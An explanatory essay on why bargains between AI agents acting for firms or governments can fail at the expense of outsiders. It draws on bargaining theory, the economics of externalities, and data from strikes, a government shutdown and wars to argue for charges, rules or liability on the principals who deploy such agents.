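# Failed bargains between AI agents as a cost to third parties, and the case for restricting the people who deploy them

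## What does it mean for a bargain between AI agents to fail at other people's expense?

An AI agent is a software system that acts with some independence on someone's behalf. People, firms and governments use some of these agents to bargain, which involves making offers, answering counter-offers, and accepting or refusing terms. When a negotiation ends without a deal, both sides go without what the deal would have brought them. Sometimes people who took no part in the negotiation, and had no say over which agents conducted it, lose too. These losses to third parties are the basis for a proposal to restrict the people and organisations that deploy bargaining agents, through charges, rules or legal liability.

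In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer of intravenous fluid and a distributor each use an AI agent to negotiate the renewal of their yearly supply contract, which is about to run out. The manufacturer would gain from any price above $4.4 million and the distributor from any price below $4.6 million, so both would gain at $4.5 million. Neither agent has the other side's limit. The manufacturer's agent won't accept less than $4.52 million, the distributor's agent won't offer more than $4.48 million, and the contract lapses. A hospital that buys its fluid from the distributor month by month, with no guarantee of supply, runs short. It loses $600,000 from postponing operations and paying idle staff, and it pays another seller $100,000 above the usual price for what fluid it can find.

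The two firms are the principals, the parties the agents bargain for. The hospital is an outsider, someone who is affected by the bargain but is neither a principal nor an agent in it. The surplus is what the principals together gain from a deal compared with having no deal, here $200,000. An impasse is any bargain that ends without a deal. A breakdown is an impasse in which some deal would have left both principals better off. If the manufacturer had needed at least $4.7 million, the lapse would have been an impasse but not a breakdown, and both agents would have been right to walk away, even though the hospital would still have run short.

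Agents also differ in how much risk of breakdown they will accept. An agent's conflict aversion is its readiness to give up some of its principal's share to make breakdown less likely. A soft agent has a lot of it and a hard agent has little.

The literature uses "conflict" in different ways. Here it means costly action that follows a failed bargain, such as a strike, a lawsuit or a war. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests overlap only in part. An outcome is on the frontier when no change could help one party without hurting another. The paper acknowledges that this definition is broader than common usage, and it covers the exhaustion of a shared fishery as well as warfare. The lapsed contract is already a conflict by that definition, but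 in the narrower sense used here it is a breakdown, and conflict begins only if, say, the manufacturer sues. More importantly for outsiders, the paper's frontier takes account of only the parties to the interaction, so two firms can reach an outcome on it that leaves a hospital, or the firms' customers, worse off.

### Why capable bargainers fail

The agents in the example missed each other by $40,000 with $200,000 to share. One might put this down to clumsy bargaining and expect better agents to cure it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly ordinary conditions no amount of skill would. Their setting has one seller with a single indivisible object and one buyer who wants it. Their theorem assumes that:

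- each side knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range, independent of its own;
- every value in each range has some chance of occurring, and the two ranges overlap;
- both sides are risk-neutral, and each one's satisfaction is simply the value of the object, if it has it, plus its money;
- either side can stay away if it expects to lose by taking part, and nobody outside puts in money.

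Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can ensure that rational parties trade if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

Each side gains by misstating its limit. A manufacturer that would accept $4.4 million does better by acting as if it needed more. The exaggeration raises the price when the deal goes through, but loses the deal when the buyer's limit is close to $4.4 million. A procedure could make honesty worthwhile by rewarding both sides for it, but Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the rewards would add up to more than the trade produces. Cleverer rules don't help, because any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both sides confidentially report their true values to a broker, who works out what they would have done in the original game. A proof for honest reporting therefore covers every game.

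In their worked example, both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose both firms' figures in the supply negotiation are likewise equally likely to fall anywhere between $4 million and $5 million. The best procedure then completes the sale only when the buyer's figure exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, or $250,000. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple procedure that achieves this, in which both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a manufacturer with a figure of $4.4 million asks for about $4.52 million, and a distributor with a figure of $4.6 million offers about $4.48 million. These are the prices in the supply example, so the contract lapsed even though both agents played as well as anyone could under the best rules available.

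In the same example, seven in sixteen of the worthwhile deals fail, yet the principals lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gains, because the deals that fail are the ones with a small surplus. A breakdown in this example always costs the two firms less than $250,000 between them, but nothing limits the hospital's loss in the same way.

The theorem does not rule out efficient trade in every case. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade can also be possible without the assumption about money, if the parties' preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information. An outside subsidy can also make trade efficient, and in the uniform example the smallest sufficient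 subsidy is a sixth of the range, or roughly $167,000 per negotiation.

Whether AI agents' information has to stay private is an open question. Hammond and colleagues judge that general advances in AI may not solve these failures by default, because the failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability. But they also cite work by DiGiovanni and Clifton in which agents make new efficient outcomes possible by revealing private information on condition that it will not be used against them. This may be easier for software whose code others can inspect than it is for people. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect breakdowns to persist among very capable agents, but it does not prove that they must.

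Open conflict is harder to explain than a missed sale, because fighting destroys something the parties could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two players who can either split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so the puzzle is why they would ever fight when any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both.

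Fearon's first answer is that the players have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If each player is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each gains by overstating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In July 1914, for example, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect bluster from St Petersburg.

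The second answer is that the parties may be unable to trust each other's promises. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep its later demands modest, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now, even though both understand each other perfectly and neither wants the losses. In business, where the stakes are lower, a distributor may turn down a good price if signing means dropping its second supplier, because nothing would then stop the manufacturer from charging more next year.

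Fearon allowed a third possibility, that the stakes can't be divided, but found it less convincing. Powell (2006) argued that this is actually a commitment problem. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Powell's example of two countries that agree on each side's odds of winning a war over a territory. They could avoid the war by drawing lots at those odds, but they would need some assurance that the loser would accept the result.

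If agents fight because they can't trust each other's promises, the ability to make binding promises should help, and Hammond and colleagues expect AI systems to be useful for this. But an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat or a demand. Clifton illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 10. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided that the other sees it in time and can still steer. If two agents make such commitments at about the same moment, they crash. Hammond and colleagues add that this sort of commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can undo it, which gives principals a reason to hand the decision to a machine.

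Even if neither driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, Chicken has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. With Clifton's numbers, each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. Adding a pedestrian at the spot where they would collide doesn't change the crash rate, because the rate depends only on the drivers' own gains and losses.

Fearon set this last kind of case aside. One explanation of war is that leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. Fearon thought this explanation was very important in practice, but he chose to study states that act as single units. The case for restricting principals starts from this explanation.

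### Losses that fall outside the bargain

Economists call the pedestrian's injury an externality, an effect of a choice on other people for which the chooser neither pays nor is paid. In the classic treatment, *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Pigou describes one person who, while providing a paid service to a second, harms others who have no practical way to obtain compensation. Factory smoke is the familiar example. Pigou also includes investments abroad that lead to war or to preparations against it, and would deduct those costs from the investors' return before counting the nation's gain. He wrote about failed bargains too. *Industrial Peace* reports that during the coal strike of March 1912, unemployment among British trade unionists as a whole reached 11 per cent, against an average of 5½ per cent for March over the years 1903–12.

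Some losses to outsiders are largely offset by other people's gains. Pigou considers a new process that lowers the price of a product and so hurts the owners of older plant. Buyers gain as much from the lower price as the owners lose, and Pigou concludes that it would be a mistake to make railways compensate canals. Such effects are usually called pecuniary. They reach people only through prices or lost custom, and someone else's gain or loss largely matches them. The hospital's bill includes a pecuniary loss of $100,000, the amount it overpays for fluid, which goes to another seller (less whatever extra that seller spends to supply it at short notice). The bill also includes $600,000 in idle staff and postponed operations, which nobody gains. A claim that breakdowns harm outsiders has to rest on losses with no matching gain, and adding up everyone's complaints would overstate the harm.

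Pigou saw that the two contracting parties will not correct such a harm by changing their terms, because it falls on somebody else. The state can correct it with a tax on the harmful activity or a subsidy for a helpful one. In the textbook version, the charge equals the harm. If a lapse carried a $600,000 charge, the two firms would lose $800,000 by failing to agree instead of $200,000, so their loss would match the full real cost to everyone.

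In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that this way of thinking overlooks the reciprocal nature of harm. Protecting the farmer from straying cattle harms the cattle-raiser, so the question is which harm is more serious. Coase then showed that the parties may settle the matter without a tax. Suppose a third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, the steer costs an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer kept off, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. The steer costs the same in both cases, so the law affects only who ends up richer, not the size of the herd.

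That conclusion assumes that bargaining is free, which Coase called very unrealistic. People must find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and this often costs more than the bargain is worth. Coase names direct government regulation as one alternative to bargaining over smoke, which can affect a vast number of people. Economists still dispute what the theorem means, and *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) counts it among the most influential and controversial ideas in economics since the Second World War.

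Coase's reply might work in the supply case if there were a single hospital and it knew about the renewal. The hospital could offer the firms money to settle, which is the outside subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite had in mind. It could also keep a larger stock of fluid, which might be cheaper than anything the firms could do. With forty hospitals and several thousand patients, the reply is unlikely to work, because most of them would not know about the negotiation and each would prefer that the others paid. Coase's remedy for a failed bargain is also another bargain, in which the hospital has private information of its own and the firms have a reason to seem closer to breakdown than they are. Coase noticed the same temptation in a cattle-raiser who enlarges the herd in order to be bought off. He thought it would not change where the parties finally settled, but that seems too hopeful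 when agents can bind themselves to threats.

### The argument in steps

The case for restricting principals draws on all of this work but goes further than any of these authors did. It needs seven premises.

1. Capable agents will go on failing, some of the time, to reach deals that would have left both principals better off. Myerson and Satterthwaite and Fearon supply the reasons, and Hammond and colleagues extend them to AI.
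2. Principals influence how often this happens through the agents they choose, and a principal can gain by sending a harder agent than would be best for everyone.
3. Breakdowns and the conflicts that follow them impose real losses on outsiders, and these exceed what outsiders gain from other breakdowns, such as the failure of two sellers to agree on fixing their prices. Pigou shows that such losses occur but does not strike the balance.
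4. Nothing already in place closes the gap. The principals' own losses, their reputations, the way developers train agents, and side-deals of Coase's kind leave agents harder than they would be if principals bore the whole cost.
5. Someone can estimate the harm, and trace it to a principal's choice of agent, well enough to act on.
6. At least one charge, rule or form of liability would prevent more harm than it causes, counting the good deals that it discourages and the advantage that it hands to tough opponents.
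7. Restricting principals in this way does not wrong them, or the harm to outsiders is grave enough to justify the wrong.

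## Why would principals choose agents that are too ready to fight?

A principal decides how hard its AI agent bargains. The manufacturer in the supply example does this when it tells its agent how far above $4.4 million to hold out, or when it picks one vendor's agent over another's. The principal gets all the benefit of the better terms a harder agent wins but bears only part of the loss from the deals that agent fails to reach, so it has a reason to choose an agent that bargains harder than would be best for everyone.

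### What the principal leaves out

Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) models this trade-off for two people dividing a pie. They simultaneously choose how tough to be. Being tougher brings a larger share but raises the risk that the talks collapse and both get nothing. The model can be adapted to AI agents by making the players principals who choose how tough their agents will be, instead of bargaining for themselves, and by adding harm to people outside the bargain when talks collapse.

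Let t₁ be the hardness of the first principal's agent and t₂ the hardness of the second's. The probability of breakdown, p, rises with both. If there is a deal, the principals divide a surplus S, and the first principal's share, s₁, rises with t₁ and falls with t₂. A breakdown costs the first principal c₁ on top of the lost deal (legal fees, say, or the search for a new supplier). It costs the second principal c₂ and outsiders E. The first principal's expected payoff is

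U₁ = (1 − p)s₁S − pc₁

and the expected total for everyone is

W = (1 − p)S − p(c₁ + c₂ + E).

The shares drop out of W, because the way the principals divide the surplus makes no difference to the total.

Now suppose the first principal makes its agent slightly harder. Write s′ for the increase in its share per unit of hardness, and p′ for the increase in the probability of breakdown. The principal gains (1 − p)s′S from better terms and loses p′(s₁S + c₁) from more frequent breakdowns. It goes on adding hardness as long as the gain is larger, and stops where

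(1 − p)s′S = p′(s₁S + c₁).

At that point a little more hardness makes no difference to the first principal, but it still lowers W, by p′(S + c₁ + c₂ + E) per unit. The whole of that fall lands on other people, in three parts:

- (1 − p)s′S, the share that the first principal takes from its counterpart;
- p′(s₂S + c₂), the counterpart's loss from more frequent breakdowns;
- p′E, the loss to outsiders.

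Only p′E is a harm to outsiders. The other two terms are harms to the other principal, who can respond with a tougher agent or try to agree on limits. A case for restricting principals on behalf of outsiders has to rest on p′E alone, because counting all three terms would overstate it.

In this model extra hardness never does any good overall, because every failure is a breakdown. In real bargaining it can do some good, because some impasses are not breakdowns, and E is negative when the failed deal was a price-fixing agreement.

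In Rasmusen's example, the principals halve their own expected payoffs, even before counting any harm to outsiders. He sets the probability of breakdown at the sum of the two toughness levels divided by 12, and makes each player's share proportional to that player's toughness. In equilibrium both choose a toughness of 3. They split the pie evenly when they agree, but they agree only half the time, so each expects a quarter of the pie. If both had chosen zero toughness, each would have received half. The split is even because a player with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so has less reason to press harder.

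The 50 per cent figure depends on the formula. When Rasmusen lets the risk start low and climb more steeply, the equilibrium breakdown rate drops to a third, then a sixth, and can get arbitrarily close to zero. The theory therefore predicts that bargainers will be tougher than is best for them jointly, but not by how much. Breakdown also becomes more likely with more bargainers, because each is mostly risking the others' shares. Under the original formula, its probability is 67 per cent with three bargainers and 90 per cent with ten. Rasmusen calls this a negative externality, though it falls on the other bargainers rather than third parties.

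More skilful bargaining can make breakdown more likely. In another of his examples, one player is better than the other at pressing for a larger share without wrecking the deal, but uses that advantage to press harder. When the players are equally able, the chance of breakdown is 60 per cent, and each gets half the pie if they reach a deal. When one is better, the chance of breakdown is 72 per cent, and the better bargainer gets 80 per cent of the pie if they reach a deal. The better bargainer's expected payoff rises only slightly, from 0.20 of the pie to 0.22, while the opponent's falls from 0.20 to less than 0.06. Third parties harmed by breakdowns would prefer the players to be equally able.

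### A worked example

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a deal would produce a surplus of 100. If bargaining breaks down, the principals lose only the deal, and outsiders lose 60. Each principal can send either a soft agent or a hard one.

| Agents | Chance of breakdown | Split of the surplus | First principal | Second principal | Outsiders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
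| Both soft | 2% | 50/50 | 49 | 49 | −1.2 | 96.8 |
| First hard, second soft | 10% | 65/35 | 58.5 | 31.5 | −6 | 84 |
| Both hard | 30% | 50/50 | 35 | 35 | −18 | 52 |

A hard agent earns 58.5 against a soft agent, while a soft one earns 49. A hard agent earns 35 against another hard agent, while a soft one earns 31.5. A principal therefore does better with a hard agent whatever the other side does (economists call such a choice dominant). Two principals who each choose sensibly end up with 35 each, when they could have had 49 each if both had chosen soft agents. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each gains by refusing to.

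All three neglected effects appear when the first principal switches from soft to hard against a soft agent. Taking 15 more points of the surplus is worth 13.5, because the agents reach a deal nine times in ten. The first principal loses 4 from the extra eight percentage points of breakdown, for a net gain of 9.5. The counterpart loses the same 13.5 in share and another 4 from breakdown, and outsiders lose 4.8. Most of the damage therefore falls on the parties to the bargain. The same is true when both principals switch from soft agents to hard ones, since they lose 28 between them and outsiders lose 16.8.

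Sending a hard agent is the dominant strategy here only because two hard agents still reach a deal 70 per cent of the time. If they failed more than 37 per cent of the time, a principal facing a hard agent would do better to send a soft one. The game would then be Chicken, in which each side wants to be the only hard one. A charge for breakdowns could also change which type is the better choice. We would need experiments to find out whether real AI negotiators behave like either type.

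### Sending someone who can't back down

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a principal might do better with an agent that really is tough than with a soft one told to act tough. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will pay only $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with someone else under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees this must choose between $16,000 and no sale.

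Schelling described two ways in which an agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. The principal can give the agent instructions that are visible to the other side and difficult or impossible to change, or it can use an agent with different incentives. A driver's threat to go to court over an accident is not very convincing, but an insurance company's is, because the company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases. A firm could fix its AI agent's limits before the talks begin and leave nobody on call to change them, or it could choose a system whose training has made it stubborn.

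A commitment works only if the other side can see it and understands it. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, the bargainer has given up flexibility for nothing. A principal with a hard agent therefore has a reason to advertise this. Schelling also saw that the tactic can fail when both sides commit, as in Chicken. If two people bargain by letter, and a signed offer binds the person who signs it, each may sign an incompatible offer before the other's letter arrives. Principals who choose their agents at the same time run the same risk.

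Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, later modelled what happens when both sides delegate. Two nations bargain over a public good, such as cuts in carbon emissions, and in each nation a principal picks a citizen to negotiate. When the negotiators also decide what their nation does if talks fail, each principal gains by sending someone who cares less about the public good than she does, because failure then looks worse to the other side. If both do this, the agreement provides less of the public good than the principals would have agreed on in person, and both may end up worse off than without talks. If the principals instead decide for themselves what their nation does after talks fail, neither ends up worse off than without talks, but at least one is still worse off than if both had negotiated in person. Segendorff, in *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, then let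 the principals choose how much power to give away, and found that in equilibrium they give away all of it.

Segendorff's negotiators always reach an agreement, however, because his formula for the outcome rules out failure. His result supports the claim that principals will choose agents unlike themselves, but it doesn't show that breakdowns follow. In other models, seeking a bargaining advantage need not cause breakdowns. In *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision*, principals hand decisions to agents whose rules the other side can't see. This benefits the party that answers the offer, and no worthwhile deal fails as a result. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, starts from Schelling's idea that bargainers lose something by backing down and finds that those who are familiar with each other agree at once.

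Hard agents are more dangerous when principals choose them before knowing what the agents will face. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) treats countries as the principals and their leaders as the agents. A leader with a bias of 3 gives the gains from war, relative to the losses, three times as much weight as the country as a whole would. In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Two unbiased leaders keep the peace and pay each other nothing. If only one leader has a bias of 3, the unbiased leader pays the other 10 to avoid a war. If both have a bias of 3, they fight, and each country is left with 90 on average. Each country would like to be the only one with a biased leader. Jackson and Morelli expect one country to choose a biased leader and the other to pay,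 with no war.

They then make the spoils uncertain, so that the winner takes either 40 or 60, and let one country choose its leader first. A leader with a bias of 2 obtains a payment of 5 if the spoils are 40 and 10 if they are 60. A leader with a bias of 3 obtains 10 if the spoils are 40 but starts a war if they are 60. With these numbers, the more warlike leader is the better choice as long as the chance of the larger spoils is below one in five. The country then accepts a real risk of a war it doesn't want to get a better payment the rest of the time. Krainin and Slinkman (2017), in *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extended the model to long-lived leaders and found that a country able to select its leader always picks one biased towards war.

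In *Bargaining on Behalf of Others and How to Fix It*, Hwang (2025) explains how agents can become too aggressive even for their own principals. In Hwang's model, agents know more than their principals about what the other side will accept, and some agents dislike long negotiations more than others do. When an agent settles early, the principal can't tell whether the agent used good judgement or just disliked long negotiations, and may replace the agent. Agents who want to keep their jobs therefore hold out even when they expect to fail and believe that holding out will hurt the principal. Hwang is writing about members of Congress and union leaders, but comes closer than Schelling or Segendorff to the full case for restricting principals by pointing out that gridlock and strikes also harm the public, consumers and other firms.

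Hwang's agents are people who could lose their wages. An AI agent may not care whether its principal replaces it, but replacement could have much the same effect. If firms drop an agent whenever it seems to have settled for too little, the agents still in use after a few years will be the ones that bargain hard. Hammond and colleagues include selection pressures among their seven risk factors for groups of AI agents.

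### What the principals could settle between themselves

In the worked example, two hard agents leave each principal 14 worse off than two soft ones would. The principals therefore have a reason to agree that both will send soft agents, even if they don't care about outsiders. This is Coase's reply again, with the principals making the side-deal. Such an agreement would cut the expected loss to outsiders from 18 to 1.2. Jackson and Morelli's model gives the reply some support, since two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that avoids war if treaties are binding. But Jackson and Morelli also warn that payments and enforceable treaties may indirectly cause war, because a country has a reason to choose a belligerent leader only when others can pay to keep the peace.

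The agreement also has to hold, because each principal would gain 9.5 by breaking it and sending a hard agent. If the two expect to bargain again, the threat of hard agents in every later bargain may deter this. In the example, the threat is enough when the chance of each further bargain is at least about 40 per cent. However, Clifton calls punishing forever after one lapse extremely dangerous, and notes that this strategy has done poorly in experiments. Two soft agents fail to agree one time in fifty, and a principal who mistook one of those failures for cheating would end the cooperation permanently.

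Software offers another way to enforce the agreement. Clifton describes a program devised by Tennenholtz for players who can read each other's code. The program cooperates only if the other side's code is identical to its own. If each principal sends an agent that is soft towards an exact copy of itself and hard towards anything else, both principals get 49. A principal who switches to another agent will meet a hard one and get at most 35, so neither has a reason to switch. Contracts with human agents can sometimes enforce the agreement too. Segendorff reports that Fershtman and colleagues (1991) showed that principals who can choose from a wide range of payment schemes for their agents can secure any outcome they could have reached by cooperating.

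Such arrangements are fragile. Clifton points out that reading a robot's code does not prove that the code controls which button the robot presses. Firms may also be unwilling to show a rival how their agent bargains, since the code could reveal the limits the agent is supposed to hide. But for AI systems that people can inspect reliably, the Coasean reply is stronger than it has usually been for human negotiators.

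The argument for restricting principals still holds after this reply in two kinds of case. In the first, the principals can't enforce their agreement, and outsiders lose 16.8 more than they would with soft agents. But hard agents would still be the dominant choice if E were zero, so the harm to outsiders doesn't explain why the principals chose badly. A rule requiring both principals to use soft agents would leave each of them 14 better off, and they might well welcome it.

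In the other kind of case, the principals cooperate perfectly and still do too little to prevent breakdown. Even two soft agents sometimes fail to agree, if only because each has private information. Suppose the principals could reduce the chance of breakdown from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by spending 1.3 between them, perhaps on a human mediator or a short extension of the old contract while talks continue. That reduction is worth 1.0 to the pair and 1.6 to society as a whole, so the pair turns the measure down even though society would gain from it. This is a pure externality, and goodwill between the principals would not remove it.

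The loss in that example is only 0.3, compared with the 44.8 that separates two soft agents from two hard ones. How much it matters elsewhere depends on how large the outsiders' loss is relative to what the principals have at stake. Two cooperating principals will spend up to S + c₁ + c₂ for each unit by which they lower the probability of breakdown, but each unit is worth S + c₁ + c₂ + E to everyone together. In the supply example, making a lapse one percentage point less likely is worth $2,000 to the firms and $8,000 once the hospital's real loss is included. The firms would therefore turn down a $5,000 precaution that achieved this, even if they trusted each other completely.

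### Whether developers would solve the problem first

Clifton does not count on the companies that build AI agents to make them less prone to conflict before any principal has to choose, though they could. The agenda concerns transformative AI, meaning systems that change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and it gives several reasons why such systems may not bargain peacefully by default. Human overseers may dictate how a system bargains, and Clifton doesn't expect them to use rational strategies consistently. Training that resembles evolution may give systems human habits, such as refusing an unfair offer even when refusing leaves them worse off. Even rational agents may settle on incompatible ways of cooperating.

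Clifton also worries about commitment races, in which agents or their overseers rush to commit to a threat before the other side does. Greater transparency might slow such a race, because a country that watches its rival closely can spot a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. It might also speed the race up, because a commitment is more useful when the other side can see it. A safer commitment is to carry out the threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. This works when both agents would pick the same split, but may fail when they disagree about what split is reasonable.

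The agenda covers outsiders only briefly. Clifton suggests case studies of ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion, which might investigate damage to third parties, among other things. Clifton also describes a result by Fey and Ramsay about two countries that know what a war would cost them but not how strong the other is. A peaceful settlement exists only if the costs of war to them are large enough, so a neighbour's losses make no difference, just as the pedestrian's made none in Chicken.

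In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges (2021) asks whether developers would, unprompted, solve the problem of catastrophic bargaining failures between powerful AI systems. Such failures could happen even if each system does what its developer wants. Torges compares this with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a disaster and still came close to one. Systems from different developers may disagree about what split is fair or which threats are bluffs. Leaving the problem to later, more capable systems may not help, because they would still have to bargain over which idea of fairness to adopt.

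A developer acting alone could build a system that accepts any deal offered. Torges thinks developers would reject this, because others could exploit such a system. The system would be an extreme version of the soft agent that earns 31.5 against a hard one. Developers would therefore have to coordinate, and Torges thinks they are better placed to do so than their future systems. The developers don't yet know which arrangement would favour whom, so they have less to fight over.

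Even so, Torges finds no guarantee that the developers will succeed. The article compares them to two friends who want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can follow. In a close race, they may commit to incompatible designs before either sees what the other has done, and over a series of releases each may hold out for the standard that suits it. Cooperation is easier here than in the worked example, because neither developer gains by breaking an agreement. If developers could fail here, they could fail more easily where they would gain by cheating.

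Torges adds that developers will find coordination worthwhile if they expect to gain more from it than they lose. The cooperating principals applied the same test when they turned down a precaution worth 1.6 to everyone. Torges is more hopeful about a small group of private developers who understand the stakes and care about them, since they might count harm to others as their own loss. But competition law can limit mergers and agreements between rivals. Torges is also writing about stakes as high as human extinction, which may move a developer more than the prospect of a lapsed supply contract and a hospital short of fluid.

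## Who loses, and who gains, when a bargain fails?

The hospital's $600,000 loss in the supply example and the outsiders' loss of 60 in the worked example are both invented. Real figures exist for some failed bargains between people, mainly where the failure was public and somebody recorded what followed.

### Strikes

On 1 July 1999, 253 nurses, technicians and other staff at Central Suffolk Hospital on Long Island went on strike. Their union wanted raises of 3 per cent a year and the hospital was offering 2 per cent. The two sides settled at 2.5 per cent after 17 days. If both would have accepted that figure on 30 June, the strike caused lost wages and disruption without benefiting either side.

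Gruber and Kleiner (2010), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, studied this strike and 49 others by nurses at New York hospitals between 1983 and 2004. Health-care unions in the United States must give ten days' notice of a strike, so the dates are exact. They compared patients admitted during a strike with those admitted to the same hospital at other times of the year, then compared the difference with that at other hospitals in the same region. Normally 1.86 per cent of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. During strikes the rate was 0.36 percentage points higher, a rise of 19.4 per cent. The hospitals admitted 38,228 patients during the strikes, which implies 138 extra deaths. The published version (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) puts the rise at 18.3 per cent, or about 130 deaths among the same number of patients.

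Admissions fell during the strikes, but the remaining patients looked much like the usual ones in age, sex, insurance and severity of illness, which suggests that mortality didn't rise just because healthier people stayed away. In 13 of the strikes, Gruber and Kleiner found reports that the hospital had hired replacement nurses. Admissions held steady in those strikes, and mortality still rose by 0.31 points. Death rates had not been climbing in the 20 days before the strikes, and the increase was concentrated among patients whose conditions needed the most nursing. The study counts only deaths in hospital, so some of the 138 people might have died soon afterwards anyway.

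The parties to the bargain were the nurses, who lost wages, and the hospitals, which lost revenue. Hospitals with no reported replacements admitted less than half their usual number of patients. Much of the lost revenue was probably a pecuniary loss, meaning a transfer to other hospitals that treated the patients instead, because total admissions in the region did not fall. But mortality rose across the region, by less than at the struck hospitals though still measurably, so the strikes did more than move deaths from one hospital to another.

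A strike can also hurt people who never use the service. In October 2003 transit workers in Los Angeles stopped the buses and trains for 35 days. The two sides were about $10 million a year apart, out of a transit budget of $2.7 billion, according to a press report quoted in Steins's *No End In Sight To L.A. Transit Strike* (2003). The most obvious outsiders were the riders. There were 400,000 of them a day, with an average income of $12,000 a year, according to a second report in Steins's *LA Transit Strike A Threat To Employment* (2003).

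Drivers lost as well. Anderson (2014), in *Subways, Strikes, and Slowdowns*, found that average highway delay rose by 47 per cent when the service stopped. He used a regression discontinuity design, which attributes a sudden jump in delay at that moment to the strike. Lo and Hall, in *Effects of the Los Angeles transit strike on highway congestion*, found that speeds fell by as much as 20 per cent and rush hours lasted up to three times as long, although the number of cars rose only slightly. Anderson argues that public transport can affect traffic this much, despite carrying only 1 per cent of the miles Americans travel, because its riders tend to be people who would otherwise drive on the most congested roads, where each extra car slows down many others.

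In a summary for Access Magazine, Anderson values the relief that transit gives Los Angeles drivers at more than $1 billion a year. At that rate, 35 days without it cost them roughly $100 million, about ten times the yearly sum in dispute. Neither the agency nor the union had to pay any of this. The agency may have saved money, since its buses and trains ran at a loss, and people wondered at the time whether it was in a hurry to settle. If so, its own cost of breakdown, c₁ in the equations for hardness, was negative. Some other effects of the strike were pecuniary, such as the fares that stranded riders paid to taxi drivers.

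### A government shutdown

When Congress fails to agree on funding, much of the US federal government has to close, as it did from 1 October to 12 November 2025. Two weeks before the shutdown ended, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares estimates for Congress, estimated its cost in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025). The CBO compared three possible shutdowns with a model of the economy without one, because there is only one federal government and so no comparison group. It projected that a six-week shutdown, the length that occurred, would lower output in the last quarter of 2025 by $28 billion. Most of this would be recovered during 2026, but $11 billion would not.

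The $11 billion is the value of the work that furloughed employees, about 650,000 on average, did not do. The rest is mainly a matter of timing. In CBO's six-week case, the government delayed $54 billion of spending on pay, purchases and food benefits, all of which CBO expected it to spend later. The law that ended the shutdown gave federal employees full back pay, so they got their wages late, and taxpayers paid for six weeks of work that furloughed employees did not do.

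The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official output figures, later estimated that the missing work cut annualised growth in the quarter by about 1.0 percentage point. By CBO's conversion, one point is about $18 billion of output, so the permanent loss may have been larger than CBO forecast. BEA could not separate the shutdown's other effects from the rest of its data.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) collected much larger estimates in *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026). The White House's Council of Economic Advisers projected a loss of $15 billion a week, which comes to $90 billion over six weeks, or eight times the permanent loss CBO estimated. The consultancy EY-Parthenon expected only about a fifth of the lost output to be gone for good, such as restaurant meals and trips that people skipped. Charging the politicians for the full temporary drop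 would therefore mean charging them for a lot of spending that was only delayed.

Output figures also miss some of the harm. CRS lists extra spending by state governments, lost entrance fees at national parks, and the inconvenience to people who could not get government services they needed. It also reports the Small Business Administration's statement that the shutdown held up $5.3 billion of loans to 10,000 small firms. That total does not show whether a firm that got its loan six weeks late lost very little or closed.

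### Wars

In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) used data on 60 economies since 1870 to compare each country's output after a war began with its own earlier trend. In the country where a war of average intensity is fought, output falls by almost 10 per cent and prices rise by about 20 per cent. Countries that fight only abroad show no fall in output on average.

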